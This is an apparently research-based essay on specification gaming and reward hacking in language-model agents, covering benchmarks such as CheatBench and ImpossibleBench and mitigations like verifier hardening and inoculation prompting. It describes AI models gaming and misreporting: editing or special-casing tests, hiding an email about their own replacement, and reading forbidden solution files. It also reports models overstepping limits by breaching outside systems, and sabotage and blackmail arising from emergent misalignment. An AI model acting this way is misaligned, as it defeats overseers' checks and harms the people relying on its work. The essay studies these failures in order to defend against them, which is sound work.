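In Boat Race, training favoured stepping back and forth because the models never sampled a complete lap. It would have favoured the lap if a group had contained one. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more reward than even a perfect walk along the safe route, so R_g − R_h is positive even when the model doesn't fail. Failure at the intended task can therefore help a shortcut win, but it isn't necessary, and it has no effect unless the model also samples a higher-reward alternative.

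(The formula leaves out GRPO's optional division by the spread of rewards, and practice at one strategy can change how well the model carries out the other.)

### Gaming at first sight

In the experiments so far, reward changed the model over many attempts. A model that has finished training can also game a new task on its first attempt, before any reward from that task has shaped its behaviour. It may have learned to do this on other tasks, or it may infer from the instructions what will score well.

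Çağatan and Zhao tested four larger models on the gridworlds without training them there. In Absent Supervisor, all four took the short route whether or not the supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini averaged a reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13. But the prompts described only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves. The models were not told that the short route was wrong, so it is hard to call their behavior gaming.

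Missing instructions explained part of the problem in Boat Race. When the researchers told one Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A version of the same model that reasons at length before acting scored 48 without that instruction.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built a broader test with eight settings:

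| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link for rating the service more often with angry customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Sales | Logging an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Easy programming problems | Passing all the tests, including one that expects a wrong result |
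| Hard programming problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer because the prompt says it will score highly |
| Multiple choice, actions | Choosing a bad action because it brings a high reward |

In the customer-service and email settings, a single decision cannot show gaming, so the researchers compared two conditions. The email assistant, for example, also saw a message recommending a new assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. The researchers counted its behavior as gaming only if it hid the message about its own replacement more often than the Slack message.

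Every leading model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. On average, the models gamed most in sales, the easy programming problems and the multiple-choice questions with the score revealed.

In the sales task, a model cannot meet the quota honestly, so gaming may be a reaction to that. On the multiple-choice questions, a model that knows the right answer can give it and lose only points. Gaming was still common there without any failure at the task, because models could tell from the prompt that the right answer would score less.

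### Before and after reinforcement learning

The tendency to game at first sight has to come from somewhere, and reinforcement learning is an obvious suspect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models whose weights are public. The second model in each pair came from the first through training that rewarded correct reasoning, with mathematics and programming problems in the mix:

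- DeepSeek V3 and R1
- Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2
- Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B
- two stages of OLMo-3-32B-Think

The later model gamed more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A rate of 10% would become 13% at the low end and 27% at the high end. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, where the earlier model had already trained on reasoning written by other models. The next smallest was 56%, for DeepSeek.

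The rate rose by an average of 301% in the three settings that involve coding and by 43% in the other five. This would make sense if the models had found loopholes in programming tasks during training and carried the habit over. But the researchers could not observe that training, so they cannot tell how much of the rise comes from reinforced loopholes and how much from a general tendency to reason harder about ways to score.

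In the more complicated settings, such as data entry, the earlier models sometimes made too little progress to reach the point where gaming was possible. Some of the increase may therefore also reflect a greater ability to game rather than a greater inclination to do so. The OLMo comparison is further complicated because its second stage also included training on preferences between answers.

Letting a model think for longer had a smaller effect. All six models compared gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot of it, so gaming does not always depend on a worked-out plan.

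If models game the task because they have no other way to finish, permission to stop should reduce gaming. The researchers tested this in the data-entry setting and the two programming settings, where the task as given is impossible. They told the model that it could skip an unsolvable task or end a programming problem with a special command. Gaming fell sharply in the OpenAI and xAI models. In the other models, the overall rate stayed about the same or rose slightly.

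Permission to stop worked better in data entry than in programming. When models were allowed to skip the missing data-entry item, Grok gamed the task in 7% of runs and every other model in less than 3%. One possible reason for the difference is that an empty file is easy to notice, but a model may not recognise that a faulty test makes the task impossible.

### Do harder tasks bring more gaming?

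In the programming settings, which compare easy and hard tasks directly, the easy problems were among the most gamed. This doesn't show that difficulty makes models less likely to try gaming, because a solution counts as gaming only if it passes the faulty test and all the others. On an easy problem, a model can write a correct program and add an exception for the faulty test, but on a hard one it may fail the ordinary tests, so an attempt at gaming wouldn't be counted.

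A measure that also counts unsuccessful attempts avoids this problem. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, use one. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organisation, developed this benchmark, which has ten categories of task. In nine of them, the agent has a job to do and could come across a way to cheat. It might have to work out where a photograph was taken, for example, with the coordinates in another file. Noticing that the file exists does not count as cheating, but trying to read it does. (The tenth category measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion.)

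CheatBench did not vary task difficulty systematically, but cheating rates differed a good deal between its categories. Averaging the published rates for its nine agents gives 83% for proving open mathematical conjectures, 81% for calculations such as factoring a large number without code, 43% for winning a board game from a favourable position, and 22% for repairing software. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest overall rate, cheated in 62% of the mathematics runs.

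This order is consistent with agents cheating more where honest work is unlikely to succeed, but the temptations also differ between categories. Story writing fits the pattern badly. Language models have little trouble writing a story to a brief, yet four of the nine agents read another candidate's story in every run.

Failure can also affect a model within a single attempt, without changing its weights, because earlier results remain in the text it is working from. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 was assessed on its ability to design a protein that binds to a target. A checking tool rejected its designs seven times. The model wrote that everything had failed and began to search for a colleague's submission, whose location had appeared in a log. It wrote that it should not read the file, then read it in the next step.

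The order of events suggests that the rejections prompted the search. But Opus 5 cheated in only 25% of the protein runs, and Phan and colleagues do not report whether it had failed more often in the runs where it cheated than in the rest. They list task difficulty among the factors that still need investigation.

A change to the chess task in CheatBench raises the same difficulty. An earlier version by Dean Valentine asked the agent to beat the best chess algorithms. When CheatBench instead asked it to demonstrate its ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. The new goal is easier to meet honestly and makes it clearer that the agent should play the moves itself. Either difference could have reduced the cheating.

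Results from older models are some evidence that failure is not the main cause of cheating. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are less capable than current agents and presumably fail more often, yet they cheated less on matched tasks than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They found fewer of the planted clues and were less likely to use the ones they found. An agent has to find a shortcut before failure can lead it to take one, and newer agents search more widely.

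*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way through and eventually tried to reach AISI's own systems, which triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI writes that it could have succeeded against less secure systems. There was no solvable version of the test for comparison.

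In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then breached a separate company, Hugging Face. Phan and colleagues note that OpenAI named reward gaming as a contributing factor. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) judged that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

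### Why current rates disagree

Recent measurements of gaming in finished models range from under 1% to nearly 80%. AISI tested five models in July 2026, with 475 runs for each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026) reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

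CheatBench followed in September, with overall rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. The security company Gray Swan published its own rates in December. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the lowest and highest rates, 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

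At least three models appear in both of the later tests:

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has a far lower rate than the other two models on both tests, but which of those two has the higher rate depends on the test. All three models have higher rates on CheatBench. The models have the same names in both tests, so most of that difference probably comes from the tests themselves, although the software around the models may also differ.

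Differences between model versions explain much of the remaining disagreement. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 48.8% of CheatBench runs, averaged over the nine categories that involve a task, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 11%. The lowest published rate on the benchmark fell just as quickly. On 22 September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) still listed the lowest rate as 48.2%, for OpenAI's Astra.

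The two later tests also measured different versions of Astra. GPT-6 Astra scored 47% on CheatBench, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% in Gray Swan's test. For the three models in the table, the Gray Swan rate was between about a third and five-sixths of the CheatBench rate. If the ratio is similar for Astra, the newer version games much less, but nobody has published results for both versions on the same test.

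The tasks also differ. AISI uses cybersecurity exercises in which a model must break into a simulated system but leave others alone. CheatBench plants a specific temptation in most of its tasks. Gray Swan's test covers 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*) and counts some behaviour as cheating that the other two might not. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them with other tests.

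The software that connects a model to its tools can also affect how often the model cheats. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of CheatBench runs with Meta's own software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. GPT-6 Astra's average cheating rate barely changed.

Researchers also count cheating differently. CheatBench counts a run as cheating even if the attempt fails, while *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, looks for gains on public data that disappear on hidden data. Three audits of agents on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, show how much such choices matter. Kouremetis (2026) recounts in *Every Model Cheats* that the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its records, and a second study found it in 3.4% of successful ones. His own study found it in 37.1%. The full paper, also called *Every Model Cheats* (2026), tested more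 models than the second study and used a broader definition that included failed attempts to cheat.

Finally, the tests differ in whether they forbid the shortcut. AISI gives its models a scope and rules, and counts only violations of them. CheatBench usually doesn't tell models to work honestly, on the grounds that an interviewer doesn't list every way of cheating either. CheatBench found that adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the model's own work could reduce cheating substantially, so part of the gap between its results and AISI's may come from the wording of the instructions.

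Kouremetis measured how prompt wording affected cheating across 22 models and 23 tasks. The cheating rate was 33.0% when the prompt didn't mention cheating and 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which included a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure. The 8.5% rate is close to AISI's rates, which also come from cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules.

But forbidding a shortcut does not always reduce its use. Four of the 22 models cheated more under one of the stricter prompts, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more on CheatBench when asked for its own work. In METR results from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, the rate of gaming rose from 80% with the original prompt to 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended.

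## What reduces unintended solutions, and at what cost?

The most direct way to stop a model from taking a shortcut is to fix the verifier so that it no longer rewards the shortcut. The designer has to find the shortcut first, and the fixed verifier must still accept legitimate solutions. Forbidding the shortcut in the prompt leaves it available, and a model that takes it anyway may still get full reward.

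### Repairing the verifier

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first checked how many verifiers need repair. They took 1,860 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks and told three language models to pass each task's checks without doing the task. The models, which were not shown the verifiers' code, found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. Because the models were told to find exploits, these figures don't measure how often agents game tasks unprompted.

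One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display software, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer. Blocking one of these tricks would leave the other two working.

Zeng and colleagues therefore automated the repair as a repeated contest. They first move the verifier into a separate workspace, where the agent can't tamper with it, and copy over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. The following steps then repeat for up to 15 rounds:

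- A *hacker* model reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task.
- If it succeeds, a *fixer* model patches the verifier or narrows the list of files that it accepts.
- A reviewer rejects any patch that weakens the checks or changes the task.
- The patched verifier must accept all the honest solutions collected so far, and a model that has not seen the verifier must be able to solve the task from scratch.

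For Terminal Bench, a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ran this loop. Stronger models then attacked the result. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks, as a share of attempts:

| Type of attempt | Original verifier | Separate workspace only | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt at the task | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
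| Attack with a guide to known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack by a model that can read the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Most correct solutions still passed. The loss was larger on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, where the pass rate for ordinary attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. But these rates count every pass, however the agent got it, so some of the lost passes may have been exploits.

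Much of the benefit comes from the checks on each patch. When the researchers removed them, the pass rate for ordinary attempts on Terminal Bench fell to 71.2%. The verifier became only slightly harder to attack, and attackers who could read it succeeded 57.5% of the time.

The method also needs honest solutions to test patches against. Zeng and colleagues selected tasks that already had them, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that nobody has solved. They did not train a model against the repaired verifiers either, so they did not measure how much gaming such training would prevent.

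A simpler form of stricter checking is to have an agent review code before it goes out. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that this let fewer exploits through, but that separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Making the shortcut expensive

If the verifier can't be repaired, the designer can penalise the shortcut. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a cost signal as well as a reward, and must maximise its reward while keeping its total cost under a limit. A common approximation multiplies the cost by a fixed weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward.

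Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small test of this. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. It can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, but the designer only wants dirt in the bin. The cost is 1 for covering dirt and 1 for still carrying dirt when the episode ends. With λ = 2, each unit of dirt has these payoffs:

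| What the robot does | Sensor gain | True reward | Cost | Sensor gain minus 2 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the dirt | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks it up and keeps it | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the sensor gain equals the true reward plus the cost, so the cost is the gap between the two objectives. The table also shows that λ must be at least 1, because with a smaller λ, covering dirt would still earn more than leaving it alone.

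An agent trained on the sensor alone reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24 and delivered nothing. An agent trained with the penalty also scored 23, never covered any dirt and delivered two of the four units. But by Osei's accounting, this second agent had a cost of 1, meaning it picked up a third unit and kept it, although the text describes its policy as free of that behaviour.

The discount may help explain this. The penalty for keeping dirt comes only at the end of the episode, and each step of delay reduces its weight by 5%. After a delay of 14 steps, a penalty of 2 counts as 0.98, less than the 1 point for picking up the dirt. Ignoring the potential-based shaping that Osei also used, an agent that picks up dirt early and keeps it does slightly better than one that leaves it on the floor.

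It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards the first agent's. Both agents trained on a single layout.

Osei proves that if the total cost has a hard limit K, the number of deliveries is at least the sensor gain minus K. A robot that never touches any dirt also satisfies this guarantee, since its deliveries and sensor gain are both zero. The guarantee also depends on the cost covering every way to raise the count without making a delivery. If the robot could block the sensor, for example, it could raise the count without adding to the cost.

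### Limiting how far training can move the policy

A designer who can't list the tricks can penalise change itself. Engineers often train language models to maximise:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where *r* is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model starts by solving a problem honestly in 20% of attempts and gaming the verifier in 1%, and both earn a reward of 1:

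| Policy | Solves honestly | Games | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| Best policy with β = 1 | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| Best policy with β = 0.5 | 63% | 3% | 34% |
| Best policy with β = 0.2 | 93% | 5% | 2% |

The penalty preserves the starting ratio between answers with equal rewards, so honest answers remain twenty times as common as gaming. This helps if honest answers were more common at the start, but on a problem that the model solves in only 0.1% of attempts, gaming would remain ten times as common as honest success. A strong penalty keeps gaming rare but leaves the model failing often.

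The penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, try to limit the direction. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are large tables of numbers, and training changes many of these numbers at once. The researchers first train the model briefly on examples that offer no loophole and find the few directions in which the weights changed most. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along these *trusted directions* and discard the rest.

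They tested this on a three-billion-parameter model, using mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. To measure true performance, they removed the loophole. The table gives the average true reward, where an epoch is one pass through the training problems:

| Method | Highest value | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
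| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole heavily within about 50 steps, even with a weak KL penalty. With five or ten trusted directions, this took about 200 steps, and with one it did not happen in 400 steps. More directions let the model learn more, as the highest values show, but also make the loophole easier to find.

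This is a preliminary study of one small model. Deng and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and two ways of smoothing the updates, but not with an equally tight restriction to random directions. It is therefore unclear whether the clean examples identified the right directions or whether any equally tight restriction would have slowed the gaming. The method also requires some training data that the designer knows is free of loopholes.

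### Tests that no honest program can pass

An agent with an impossible task can only fail or cheat, unless the designer gives it another way to finish. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by altering the tests for programming problems to contradict the written instructions. Some tasks changed one expected answer, so that a test might require a function to return 3 where the instructions imply 2. Others kept the original test and added a second one with a different expected result for the same input.

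The prompt requires the agent to follow the instructions where they conflict with the tests, so the agent can pass only by cheating. The benchmark has 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve real software with many files, and 103 shorter tasks based on LiveCodeBench. Each task comes in both versions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short problems with one changed answer, it cheated on only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that evaluated as equal to any piece of text.

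Newer models still cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran ImpossibleBench on four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and each cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks.

Stricter wording greatly reduced cheating on the short problems with contradictory tests. The loosest prompt asked for code that passed all the tests, and the strictest told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The strictest prompt also gave the model something else to do, so the stricter wording may not explain the whole drop. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

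Instructions also work best when the designer already knows about the loophole. Roth and colleagues put the solution and tests for each Terminal Bench task in a folder marked as off limits, and recorded whether agents opened them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs without a warning, in 15.9% with a general warning not to exploit vulnerabilities, and never when told to leave solution and test files alone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general warning raised the rate from 47.7% to 59.8%. The general warning is the realistic case, because a designer who knew about the leaked files could remove them.

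Hiding the tests brought cheating on ImpossibleBench close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored that performance. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not prevent other kinds of cheating.

### Paying an agent to stop

Zhong and colleagues then told the models they could end a task by flagging it for a human. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. In their eight-setting study, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also gave models permission to stop and found a similar difference between developers' models. The option slightly lowered performance on the original tasks, presumably because models sometimes gave up on problems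 they could have solved.

These models had finished training, and the option to stop came with no points attached. In training, the designer has to decide what stopping is worth. Suppose an honest success earns 1 and a failed attempt earns 0. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* earns *p* on average by trying, so it should stop whenever stopping pays more than *p*:

| Reward for stopping | Impossible task | Task it solves 30% of the time | Task it solves 80% of the time |
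|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Tries | Tries | Tries |
| 0.2 | Stops | Tries | Tries |
| 0.5 | Stops | Stops | Tries |
| 1 | Stops | Stops | Stops |

An agent has no reason to stop, even when the task is impossible, if stopping earns less reward than a failed attempt, and it has no reason to work if stopping earns as much as an honest success. Between these limits, a higher reward for stopping makes the agent give up on more tasks that it could sometimes do.

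Even if the reward for stopping stays between the limits, an agent that is still learning may quit before it has had enough practice to succeed, like the wolf that ran into a boulder. For example, a reward of 0.2 for stopping would teach a beginner to abandon a task that it solves 10% of the time but could have mastered. A designer can avoid this by adding some impossible tasks and rewarding the agent for stopping only on those.

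Stopping also has to earn more than gaming. An exploit that always works earns 1, the same as an honest success, so no sensible reward for stopping can match it. If the verifier catches half of all exploits and gives each of those a reward of −1, gaming earns 0 on average, which is less than a reward of 0.2 for stopping. The option to stop therefore works best alongside a verifier that catches a good share of exploits.

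### Telling the model that gaming is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit what else a model learns from gaming its training tasks, on the assumption that some gaming will happen. The developer states in the training prompt that gaming is acceptable, then removes that statement after training.

*Inoculation Prompting* illustrates the idea with a model trained on answers that are all in Spanish and capital letters. If the training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English. The suggested explanation is that the prompt already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

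The main reason to use this method with gaming is to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found this in 2025 in models that learned to game programming tasks through reinforcement learning. The models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. When the training prompt described gaming as acceptable, the models still gamed the tasks but did not develop these wider problems.

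Jose and Stastny reproduced this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. They scored each trained model for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail to prevent the installation of a monitoring system. Models that learned to game the tests without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those that learned with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to game the tests. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in a 2026 replication with the models they tested.

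A developer might prefer to teach the model beforehand that gaming is acceptable, so that it needs no special prompt later. Jose and Stastny tried this by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented gaming as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of gaming, even when challenged. But after it learned to game, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without any inoculation.

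The most serious gap is that the bad behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the one used in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name. With inoculation, most of the trained models almost never did so under an empty system prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time under the training prompt, which had asked for an unexpected character in role-play. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often produced the same result.

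Those experiments trained the model on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which may make the problem smaller. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using examples it had written itself. With the training prompt restored, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions about 12% of the time, compared with 22% when another model had written the examples. Prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer had any effect. But a second model, Qwen3-32B, showed no comparable improvement in a related test.

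Finding a prompt that works can also be difficult. *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes a dataset of realistic gaming on which almost every prompt failed, and the one that succeeded borrowed heavily from the instructions used to create the data. Anthropic adds that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Because inoculation leaves the reward for gaming in place, a model may spend its training perfecting an exploit instead of learning the task.

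Developers can instead penalise or discard the attempts in which a monitor detects gaming. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared these approaches with inoculation in a four-billion-parameter model. The best of them performed about as well as training without a loophole and did not significantly increase gaming, but results varied between runs and the monitors were imperfect. Penalising visible signs of gaming can also teach a model to hide it.

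### Blocking discoveries along with exploits

Osei could forbid covering dirt without losing anything, because covering dirt is never useful. In harder tasks, a designer who sets a limit in advance often can't tell which unfamiliar strategies are exploits and which are better ways of doing the job. A KL penalty doesn't distinguish between them either. For example, it holds back a new, correct proof method that starts with a probability of 1% exactly as much as an exploit with the same starting probability and reward.

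Repairs to a verifier can have the same effect. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, a proposed patch accepted all 11 known solutions but would have rejected a new one that needed a file the patch had left off the list. The test with a fresh solver caught the mistake, but it only protects solutions that the solver can find. A stronger agent may later find a correct solution that the solver missed.

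A strict limit on how far AlphaGo could depart from human play might have prevented some of its pointless moves in lost positions, but it would also have discouraged move 37, the surprising move that helped it beat Lee Sedol.
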